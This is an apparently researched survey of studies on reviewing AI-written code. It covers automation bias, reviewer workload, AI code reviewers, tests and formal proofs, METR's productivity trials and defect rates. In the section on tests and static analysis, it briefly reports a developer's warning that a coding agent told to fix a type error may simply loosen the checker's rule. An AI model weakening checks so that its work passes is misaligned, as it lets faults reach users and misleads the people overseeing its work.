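Neither experiment included human-written code for comparison, so neither shows that AI-written faults are harder to find than human ones. The researchers also chose the faults, and that choice greatly affected the results. Participants in the agent study fixed 75% of the refund faults but 8% of those in another task. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that serious work would get more care.

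### Confidence and automation bias

People who missed a fault usually didn't suspect it. In 79% of the attempts that left a hidden fault in place, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, they saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed more faults afterwards (51%, up from 28%), though practice may explain some of the improvement. Their confidence still didn't distinguish faulty solutions from sound ones. Confidence in Kaufman and Murali's experiment was also about 4 out of 5, whether people were right or wrong.

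The time people spent was more informative. Attempts that fixed the hidden fault took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the others. Part of that gap is the time it takes to repair a fault once found. But Kaufman and Murali's participants, who had nothing to repair, also took longer when they caught a wrong assertion (123 seconds) than when they approved one (97 seconds).

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking. One possible cause is that a run of good results makes checking seem pointless. When a hidden fault immediately followed a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is at most a hint, but it fits what Bainbridge would have predicted.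 If a single success can undo the caution that follows a visible failure, the remaining faults will become harder to notice as agents improve.

A simpler version of the idea, that people trust code more because an AI wrote it, has little support. All the code in the eye-tracking study was written by people, but Khojah and colleagues labelled some of it as AI-generated. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled parts, up to 60% more for the most complex one. The length of their eye movements didn't change, though, which suggests that they read no more closely. (The researchers didn't score how many faults people found.)

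Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each rate four pieces of code. Telling reviewers that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings. They rated identical code lower when told that the author was junior, but they didn't write more comments on it. Some reviewers wrote no comments on code with planted bugs until the researchers required at least one.

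So the danger seems to come less from the label than from signs of success, such as passing tests and a plausible explanation. Deadlines may make it worse, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that its evidence on automation bias under time pressure comes from pathologists, so the size of the effect may not carry over to code.

### Experts and novices

In the agent experiment, people who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediates 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. This is the most direct evidence that finding AI's faults takes programming skill, but it comes from only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Even the advanced group left 43% of the faults unfixed, in programs of one function.

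*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) similarly found that people with more programming experience generally produced more correct work with AI and seemed to gain more from an agent.

Kaufman and Murali, by contrast, found no evidence that experience, skill in Python or practice at writing assertions predicted who judged correctly. This may be because their task was closer to a logic puzzle than to programming, and because experience helps mainly in knowing where a program is likely to break. Their participants were also young, with a mean age of 27, so the study provides little evidence about people with 20 years on one codebase. No experiment here tested whether such people are good at remembering things like the reminder job, as they are supposed to be.

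Novices may also check less. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who build software mainly by prompting, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups had similar views of the quality of AI-written code. But about 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never check it were non-developers. Respondents may overstate how much they check, professionals perhaps most of all.

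Some juniors handle the problem by limiting what they delegate. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, who mostly decided whether to use AI by asking themselves if they could check the result. That rule is sensible, but it works only while they keep learning to check new things. Bastos and Ribeiro argue that shallow learning with AI makes that harder, just as employers are starting to ask for judgement.

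### More changes, less attention for each

Reviewers at work have more to check than laboratory participants, who look at one change and have nothing else to do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. AI-written changes were also longer, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41 for the rest.

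Careful review didn't keep up. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, the same as before, and approved about twice as many without comment. Together these figures imply that the number of changes merged or closed without a reviewer's comment roughly quadrupled:

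**3.1 × (1 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.39) ≈ 4.0**

Reviewers can read code carefully and still approve it without comment, so this overstates how much code went unexamined. But Newman and colleagues' survey suggests that people are reading less thoroughly. Among developers who could compare their work with the time before AI, 47% said they fell short of the review they wanted to give more often, and 19% said less often. For oversized changes, the figures were 60% and 13%. More than half felt more drained by reviewing than before.

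Reviewers can also no longer rely on who wrote a change to decide how closely to read it. They used to read a trusted colleague's work less closely than a newcomer's. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees now reviews every change as closely as an intern's, because it is impossible to tell how much thought the author has given it. Almost half of respondents said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain their own changes, while about a quarter said it had become less common. One interviewee often gets the answer "AI just did this and I left it like that."

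Yet He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These crude measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI had also risen from about 19% to 84%, and AI reviewers may have caught some faults that people no longer looked for.

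### Does a team with weaker juniors catch less?

A team whose juniors have learned less may let more faults through, but a senior developer usually reviews their work, so the result depends on how the two sets of checks combine.

Suppose the author catches a share *a* of the faults and the reviewer catches a share *r* of whatever is left. If the two are independent, then:

**share missed = (1 − a) × (1 − r)**

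At the fix rates from the agent experiment, if an advanced programmer reviews a beginner's work, 0.83 × 0.43, or 36%, of the faults get through. If the author is also advanced, the figure is 0.43 × 0.43, or 18%. On these numbers, replacing an advanced author with a beginner doubles the faults that get through.

However, whether the author catches a fault probably isn't independent of whether the reviewer does, because some faults are hard for everyone, like those in the task where participants fixed only 8%. In the extreme case, the author catches nothing that the reviewer wouldn't have caught. The pair then misses 43% of faults, regardless of the author's skill. The true effect should lie between nothing and a doubling, but nobody knows where.

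Weaker juniors could also do harm by using up their reviewers' attention. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) reports the effect in its title. In the interviews for *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a senior developer worried that exhausted reviewers would let through code they hadn't fully understood. Shen and Tamkin's debugging result hints that *r* might eventually fall as well, when today's juniors become the reviewers.

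No study appears to have compared teams whose juniors differ in skill and counted the faults each team misses. The closest study, by He and colleagues, covers one company as a whole. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a questionnaire about AI-written pull requests, still lists automation bias, fatigue and the skills of junior reviewers among the topics needing controlled and field studies. The inference about teams is reasonable, but it rests on experiments on individuals.

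### AI reviewers

The main counterargument is that machines can do the checking. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested how well AI reviewers find real bugs. They collected 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that someone later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the other half afterwards. The AI reviewer saw the project as it was at the time and listed problems in order of severity.

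The best model, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of about $3. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. More impressively, Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that had escaped human review. If AI review caught two-thirds of such defects in practice, it could make up for much of the lost human skill.

Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, and that people and AI together would catch 82.1%. The 50% reflects how the researchers built the benchmark, and the 82.1% is the average of 100% for the bugs people had already caught and 64.2% for the rest, so neither figure measures how well people review.

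On 800 further tasks from two very large private codebases, where this concern is most serious, performance fell by up to 25.5%. In the open-source tasks, the size of the codebase made no significant difference, but the size of the change and the kind of bug did. The odds of detecting a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge from elsewhere. In the open-source projects, 46% of bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 23% in the private ones. The bug in the date fix was not. The AI reviewers mostly read and searched, and Opus 5 ran code in fewer than one in ten steps. Some reviewers were misled by false descriptions of the change.

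The benchmark didn't count false alarms. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, of which at most one was the known bug. The others could be real problems that nobody had recorded, matters of taste, or mistakes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tend to criticise correct code too much, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers. But in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers at one company marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved. Someone has to judge each finding, and a longer list is little help to a reviewer who can't tell real bugs from false alarms.

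*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested whether a model overlooks its own mistakes in review, using only five functions, each with one planted bug. Claude's detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the code contained any clue to the rule it broke. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. In all five attempts, Claude flagged the function's assumption that the data was sorted but accepted the method as correct. A panel of Claude and models from OpenAI and Google had the same range of detection rates. A different model can catch bugs that the first misses because of its training, but it can't work out a rule from code that contains no clue to it.

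AI review hasn't clearly lightened human reviewers' workload. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said it had improved the quality of their reviews, but those who used it had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded people are the most likely to try it. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to particular places, which is a problem if the serious fault is somewhere else.

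### Tests, static analysis and proofs

Other automatic checks, such as tests, don't depend on a model's opinion of the code. An agent can write hundreds of tests in minutes, and a computer runs them the same way every time. But if the agent works from the mistaken assumption that a missing date should become empty text, it will write a test that passes when the code does that. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had the agent write tests, which the researchers consider useful only when people understand what the tests cover and leave out.

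Static analysis examines code without running it and looks for certain kinds of error, such as using a value that may be missing. It could have prevented the false payment demands if the date function returned a special "no date" value, because a strict checker can reject any calling code that ignores this case. The faulty version passes because it returns an empty text, which the checker accepts like any other text. Someone has to choose the design that makes the mistake detectable and notice if an agent later weakens it. A senior developer in *From Junior to Senior* warned that an agent told to fix a type error reported by such a tool may just loosen the rule that caused it, and that a novice might accept this.

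Formal verification, or machine-checked proof, offers the strongest guarantee. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a person or model then proves mathematically that the code meets it. A small, trusted program checks every step and rejects a wrong proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. Unlike tests, which try only some inputs, a proof covers every input the specification allows. As models get better at writing proofs, formal verification could remove most of the need for people to read code line by line.

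It doesn't remove the need to decide what to prove. Take two possible specifications for the invoicing system:

**1. For every invoice, dated or not, the date function returns a text and doesn't crash.**

**2. If the program sends a reminder for an invoice, that invoice has a due date, and the date has passed.**

A valid proof could show that the faulty change meets the first specification, but not the second, which it violates. A company would be safe only if someone had thought to write the second one, and that takes the same knowledge of the reminder job that the human reviewer lacked. A proof also rests on assumptions about everything outside the code. The program that recorded payments twice might meet a specification that assumed the payments service would wait for its reply.

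A specification is usually much shorter than the program, so reviewing it is a better use of time. But Kaufman and Murali's results suggest that reviewers may miss faults in specifications too. An assertion is a small specification, and people approved half of the wrong ones. Explanations in plain English didn't help. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people judged less accurately than with an exact explanation and felt more confident than with no explanation. The assertions were written by models from around 2023. Few participants were likely to be specialists in formal methods, so trained people might do better.

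Concrete cases may be easier to judge than formulas. When Kaufman and Murali asked ten programmers to think aloud, those who rejected an assertion had usually worked through an example where it was false. A model could generate such examples from a specification and ask people about them in ordinary questions, such as whether a draft invoice with no date should get a demand for payment. Anyone at the company could answer that, even without knowing how to program, but the model would have to pick that case out of the thousands it could ask about.

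## Trials of developers using AI on real software

Most experiments on checking AI-written code use very short programs that participants never see again. Developers at work have to keep working with the code they merge, often in systems too large for anyone to read. Researchers have to study this work directly to learn how AI affects developers' speed and the quality of their code, but this is difficult because developers choose when to use AI.

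If the invoicing company looked back over a year of finished tasks, it might find that those done with AI took half as long as the others. But its developers may have used AI for simple jobs, such as adding a column to a report, and written the payments code themselves. The AI tasks would then have taken less time, and probably had fewer defects, even if AI made no difference. If developers had instead turned to AI mainly when they were stuck, AI would look slow.

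In the most careful randomised trials, developers first describe a task, and a random draw then determines whether they may use AI on it. With enough tasks, the group with AI allowed and the group without it have about the same mix of easy and hard tasks, so a large difference in time probably comes from AI. The description has to come first because developers who already knew they could use AI might propose a bigger task or split one into two.

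Early trials mostly reported large gains. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, freelance programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more complex task and estimated that AI cut their time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Cui and colleagues compared 4,867 developers at three companies and found that those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week.

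In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object that writing a basic web server is unlike most software work. They also point out that developers with AI might finish more pull requests simply because they split their changes into smaller pieces. Researchers still disagree about what to measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across the literature, but a single study typically uses only five of them.

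### METR's trial of early 2025

METR, where Becker and colleagues work, ran its own trial from February to June 2025. The 16 developers who took part had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code, roughly the size of the invoicing company's codebase.

Each developer listed real tasks of up to about two hours, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. AI was randomly allowed on 136 of the 246 completed tasks and prohibited on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For every task, developers submitted their changes for the project's normal review and reported their total working time, including time spent on corrections the reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour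 and checked many of their screen recordings.

The main result was the percentage change in time:

**change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1**

The developers took an estimated 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages gave a slowdown of 34%, but Becker and colleagues corrected for the tasks in the AI group being slightly harder by chance, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

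The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the trial had only 16 developers. But Becker and colleagues got similar results when they measured time and analysed the data in other ways, and they found little cheating. The result is good evidence that AI in early 2025 didn't save these developers time on this work.

### Feeling faster while working more slowly

Nobody was obliged to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so it shouldn't have slowed anyone who recognised the problem. The developers didn't recognise it. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and results work out as follows:

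| Time with AI | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

After weeks of experience, the developers had barely changed their minds. They were wrong about AI but not generally bad at estimating. Tasks they expected to take long usually did.

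The recordings suggest a reason, since developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reading AI output, and doing nothing visible on screen. Work may seem quicker when it takes less effort. One participant said tasks felt easier with AI, but another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, possibly for reasons other than speed.

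Self-reports from 2026 are even more optimistic. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. The estimates can differ because someone may use AI to build in an hour a dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week, but that they might never have built without AI.

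The survey respondents also estimated that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR examined seven respondents who gave at least two estimates of ten times or more, and it was confident that the two whose public work it could inspect were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

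This matters for companies that decide how much to rely on AI by asking their developers. The people who missed hidden faults in the experiments on checking were also usually confident. In both cases, developers' impressions of their work were a poor substitute for measuring it. But the 2025 gap of about 40 percentage points comes from 16 people, so subtracting it from every later survey would be a mistake.

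### Large codebases or expert developers?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the developers' overoptimism about AI, which probably led them to use it when it didn't help. Another was unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. The other three causes concern the size of the codebases and the developers' expertise.

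The evidence about codebase size comes mainly from developers' reports. One developer who used AI to reorganise code found that it had made strange changes elsewhere, which took time to find and remove. This developer thought the reorganisation was too big for the tool, which had introduced as many errors as it fixed. Another saw Cursor edit unrelated parts of a long file. These accounts fit the difficulties that models have with large codebases, but almost every project in the trial was large, so they can't show how much size added to the slowdown.

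The evidence about expertise is somewhat better because it includes a comparison within the trial. AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well and on those they could do without looking things up, though Becker and colleagues warn that they had too few tasks to be sure of such differences. One maintainer said of specialised code that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me." AI seemed more useful on unfamiliar work. A developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change to a project) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours, but that estimate should be treated as cautiously as the others.

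The remaining cause is unwritten knowledge, which makes experts faster and models less useful because they lack it. One developer knew that an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it, but found such things hard to explain to the model. Older and larger projects tend to have more of these exceptions.

In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), Shihab and colleagues had ten undergraduates add code to an old web application they had never seen. With Copilot, the students finished tasks 35% faster and made 50% more progress. So AI sped up novices in an unfamiliar codebase at around the time it slowed experts in familiar ones. This contrast supports the explanation based on expertise, although the sample was very small and the tasks and tools also differed.

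If that explanation is right, AI saves the most time for the people who know the code least, who are also the least able to check what it wrote. Some of Shihab's students worried that they didn't understand how or why Copilot's suggestions worked. The experts in METR's trial lost time partly by finding and removing bad changes. A newcomer who missed them could have finished sooner and left the defects in.

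### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial.

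| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero, so the data are also consistent with no effect. The new group's small gain is slightly surprising because some of their projects were smaller and newer, and AI should help more on those if project size was the main problem in the first trial. However, the intervals overlap too much to support a firm conclusion.

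METR has a more serious reason to distrust these figures. By late 2025, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if developers hold back tasks they don't want to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves no time on five of them and halves the time for the other five, so it reduces the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer doesn't want to do the second five by hand and submits only the first five, the trial measures no saving. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it covers only the tasks that developers submit.

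Other problems probably made AI look less useful than it was. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers tend to abandon the longest of those tasks, the ones they finish make working without AI look quicker than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. Developers who did other work while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long the task had taken them, and their errors could have made AI look either more or less useful.

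METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the true gain. That conclusion depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they do. The blogger TFD (2026) checked this using METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of which tasks AI will speed up, even if they overestimate the savings.

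TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains would have been near the top of the observed range. This raised the overall saving from 6% to about 20%. The calculation is rough and deliberately favours AI, and TFD doesn't offer it as a best guess. But it suggests that the trial could have missed a moderate gain because of the missing tasks. A gain close to the threefold speed-up in METR's survey would require missing tasks very different from those in the trial, or tools that had improved a great deal within months.

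The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant found it believable that AI had slowed them down in early 2025, but much harder to believe that the models available a few months later would do so.

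Developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that it makes them faster, since most developers in the first trial kept using a tool that had slowed them down. The refusal could also be an early sign of deskilling. If developers get slower at working by hand, the measured advantage of AI will grow even when the tools stay the same. Neither trial tested whether developers had become slower at working by hand.

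### METR's later experiments

METR has considered several ways around the refusals. Higher pay and shorter trials might persuade more developers to accept the restriction, but would cost more. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop them from choosing tasks that suit them, but even more of them might refuse to join. Giving everyone the same task would also remove that choice, but developers would no longer be working in their own codebases.

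By mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research reports, included no new trial comparing developers with and without AI. At the end of that month, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported a pilot that avoids refusals by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a script for training a model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight:

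**8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8 times as fast**

So a better model can make a large difference to the same kind of work within a year. The pilot doesn't show how long the job would take without AI. It also used only one task, and a computer can measure success on that task directly, which isn't true of most maintenance work.

### Code that someone else has to change

A developer can finish quickly by leaving problems for the next person, but in METR's first trial, where projects had strict reviewers, the changes made with AI looked about as good as the rest. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on corrections after review when they could use AI and 9 minutes when they couldn't, but the difference could be due to chance. In the second trial, though, some developers said that the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI.

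*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to change. The experiment, run in late 2024, had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. In the second, new participants each extended a randomly assigned program from the first phase without using AI.

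The second group took about as long with either kind of code. Their finished programs also scored about the same on CodeHealth, a measure from 1 to 10 that deducts points for features that make code hard to understand, such as deeply nested conditions. (The lead researcher works for CodeScene, which produces the measure.) A further analysis suggested some improvement in CodeHealth when the original author regularly used AI, but Borg and colleagues consider any benefit small and very uncertain.

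This experiment randomly assigned which program each person received, but not who wrote with AI. People used AI in the first phase if they already used it regularly and liked it, partly because this made them less likely to break the rules. Those with AI took 30.7% less time at the median, but they may have been different kinds of programmers. For example, a difference in Java skill could have hidden a benefit of AI to the code if the most skilled programmers tended to avoid it, or harm if they tended to use it. Borg and colleagues adjusted for how skilled people said they were, which helps but can't remove every difference.

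The result is evidence against the idea that any use of AI makes code much harder to maintain. It is weaker evidence about coding agents, which weren't yet widely used when the experiment ran. Each program was also passed to a new developer only once, whereas in SlopCodeBench the agents' code usually got worse over several rounds of additions. And the next developer's speed doesn't show whether the original change broke something that neither developer looked at. Borg and colleagues name two other risks that their experiment doesn't rule out, that AI produces too much code and that developers think less about what they build.

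AI can help students work faster without improving their understanding of the code. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot* used interviews to assess what its ten participants understood. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) added a comprehension test after each set of tasks in an unfamiliar codebase, and found that students were faster but understood no more. This result agrees with most of the experiments on learning.

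Two experiments from around 2022 had different results on whether AI assistants make code less secure. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it, a result that *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) still counts among the main warnings about quality. Sandoval and colleagues found at most a small increase in serious security bugs. The results may differ because Perry's participants mostly wrote code in which security was the main difficulty, such as encryption, while Sandoval's wrote a shopping-list program in C. Both experiments used models older than ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

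### Old models and rare defects

Trials lag behind current models because new models come out before the results are published. Researchers have to recruit developers, wait for them to finish real work and then analyse it. METR published its second trial six months after starting it, while Anthropic released Opus 5 five months after Opus 4.6. Paradis and colleagues cautioned that their estimate, from Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024, might not hold for other tools or later years.

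The 19% slowdown depended on tools that often failed, and it probably no longer holds for most developers. How much time AI now saves experts in large codebases is unknown. The tendency to misjudge AI's effect depends more on people, so it may well persist after these models are replaced, though developers could start to underestimate the gain. Borg and colleagues' reassuring result most needs repeating, because developers now have AI write far more of their code.

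A larger gap is that none of METR's or Borg's trials counted the defects that reached users. Both METR trials produced changes to public projects, so someone could in principle check which ones developers later had to fix. But there may be too few changes to reveal an effect. Suppose 800 tasks were split evenly, and 20 of the 400 changes made without AI (5%) contained a serious defect, compared with 30 of the 400 made with it (7.5%). A difference at least that large would appear about one time in seven even if AI had no effect, so a trial of this size could easily miss a 50% increase in serious defects. Detecting such an increase reliably would take several thousand tasks, and far more if serious defects are rarer.

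## Defect rates in repositories and companies

Companies and public repositories hold records of millions of code changes, far more than trials cover, along with many of the bug reports, repairs and outages that followed. The drawback is that developers chose for themselves when to use AI.

Estimates from these records range from slightly fewer defects with AI to more than three times as many. They differ so much partly because researchers divide defect counts by different quantities, define defects differently, and use different methods to identify AI-written code.

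### Defects per line, per change and per developer

Developers who use AI tend to merge more changes, with more lines of code in each. At the same company, the number of defects per month can therefore rise while the number per change stays level and the number per line falls.

Cortex's *Engineering in the Age of AI* (2026) gives figures that show the problem. Cortex, which sells software for managing engineering teams, tracked development records from several organisations between late 2024 and late 2025. Developers merged 20% more pull requests each, and incidents per pull request rose 23.5%. (An incident is an event, such as an outage, that a company logs because a service has gone wrong.) If the two figures combine simply, there were 48% more incidents per developer:

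**1.20 × 1.235 = 1.48**

Customers would notice the 48% increase because they're affected by all the incidents, not the average per pull request. But combining the figures may overstate the increase. It would be smaller if the teams that merged the most extra changes had the fewest extra incidents. Cortex also compared two periods without separating code written with AI from code written without it, so the increase includes the effect of everything else that changed in that time.

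Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) has much more data, from 22,000 developers at companies that use its analytics software. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the least AI use to the two with the most:

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Lines per pull request | +51.3% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
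| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

The average pull request had 28.7% more bugs but was also 51.3% longer. Dividing one by the other suggests that bugs per changed line fell by about 15%:

**1.287 ÷ 1.513 = 0.85**

Faros doesn't calculate this, and says it still has to examine whether longer pull requests account for most of the decline in quality.

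However, bugs per line can understate how buggy AI-written software is. If a model takes 150 lines to build a feature that a person would build in 100, the two versions could have the same number of bugs per line even though the model's has 50% more bugs in total. Bugs per finished feature would be a fairer comparison, but neither Cortex nor Faros reports it.

Faros's incident figures are hard to reconcile. For both to be true of the same teams, merged pull requests would have to fall by more than half (1.579 ÷ 3.427 = 0.46), yet developers merged more of them. One possible cause is averaging percentages across teams. Suppose one team goes from 1 incident per 100 pull requests to 6, and another goes from 10 to 9. The average change is +245%, but if each team merges 100 pull requests in both periods, total incidents rise only from 11 to 15, or by 36%.

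This report isn't enough to conclude that AI triples the chance that a change causes an incident. Faros also published only statistically significant relationships, so it would have left out any measure that AI didn't affect. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) repeats the 242% figure in an account of a Google report, which makes one company's number look like two findings.

The total number of defects matters most to customers. At Spotify, monthly merged changes more than doubled as developers used AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, Spotify reviewed its quality controls, including its testing and its ability to reverse a bad release.

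### What counts as a defect

The number of defects behind the false payment demands at the invoicing company depends on how a defect is defined. A static analysis tool would report none. A study of reviewers' comments would also find none, because the reviewer approved the change. A count of later bug fixes would find one. A count of incidents might find one, or several hundred if the company opened an incident for every customer complaint.

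Cortex also reports that the change failure rate rose 30%, which it defines as the share of deployments (releases to the live system) that a company rolls back to the previous version. The payment demands would count if the company restored the previous version, but not if it left the new one running and quickly released a repair.

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) uses one of the broadest definitions of a defect. The company, which sells AI code review, compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI with 150 that didn't. The first group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request, about 1.7 times the second group's 6.45.

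Automated review found these issues, and most of them may never have caused a failure. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports 341 critical issues per 100 pull requests with AI and 240 per 100 without it. If "critical" had its usual meaning, the average pull request written without AI would contain more than two critical faults, and the projects would hardly work.

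CodeRabbit also counted issues per pull request without adjusting for the length of the change or the type of task. At the company whose technology chief told developers to double their output, the median AI-written change was 1.6 times as long as the median for other changes. If CodeRabbit's two groups differed in length by that much, length alone could explain nearly all of the gap in issues between them.

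Longer changes probably can't explain the whole difference, because they should have increased every kind of problem by about the same factor. Readability problems were more than three times as common with AI, and errors in logic and correctness were 75% more common, while spelling mistakes and hard-to-test code were more common in the human group. CodeRabbit has an obvious interest in finding that AI code needs more review, but the pattern is plausible and fits METR's finding that maintainers often rejected working patches for ignoring their project's conventions.

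### Which code counts as AI-written

Code doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it, so CodeRabbit looked for signs of AI use. These included commit messages (notes on saved sets of changes) and files left by coding agents, according to Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, an article that CodeRabbit wrote and sponsored. CodeRabbit assumed that people had written everything else, but accepts that some of it may have involved AI.

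That mistake would make AI look better than it is. Suppose a fifth of the 150 "human" pull requests were really AI-assisted and had as many issues as the labelled ones. The rest would then average 5.4 issues, and the ratio would be 2.0 instead of 1.7:

**(6.45 − 0.2 × 10.83) ÷ 0.8 = 5.36**

**10.83 ÷ 5.36 = 2.0**

The labels could also make AI look worse. An agent that works alone usually leaves its name on a commit, while a developer who takes a suggestion from a chatbot, rewrites half of it and tests it leaves no record of the AI's involvement. Studies that depend on labels may therefore mostly measure the AI-assisted code that people checked least.

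Estimates of how much code AI writes also depend on the method. Veracode, which sells security scanning, says AI generates roughly half of all committed code. *AI-Assisted Coding*, by flamehaven, traces this claim to a DX survey in which developers at more than 400 companies put the figure at 51.9% in the second quarter of 2026. DX didn't count lines of code, and interprets the number as the share of coding work that developers hand to AI. GitClear, which analyses changes in repositories, estimates that closer to a quarter of commits are AI-assisted. Anyone calculating a defect rate for "AI code" therefore has to choose between denominators that differ by a factor of about two.

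### Warnings in 300,000 AI-labelled commits

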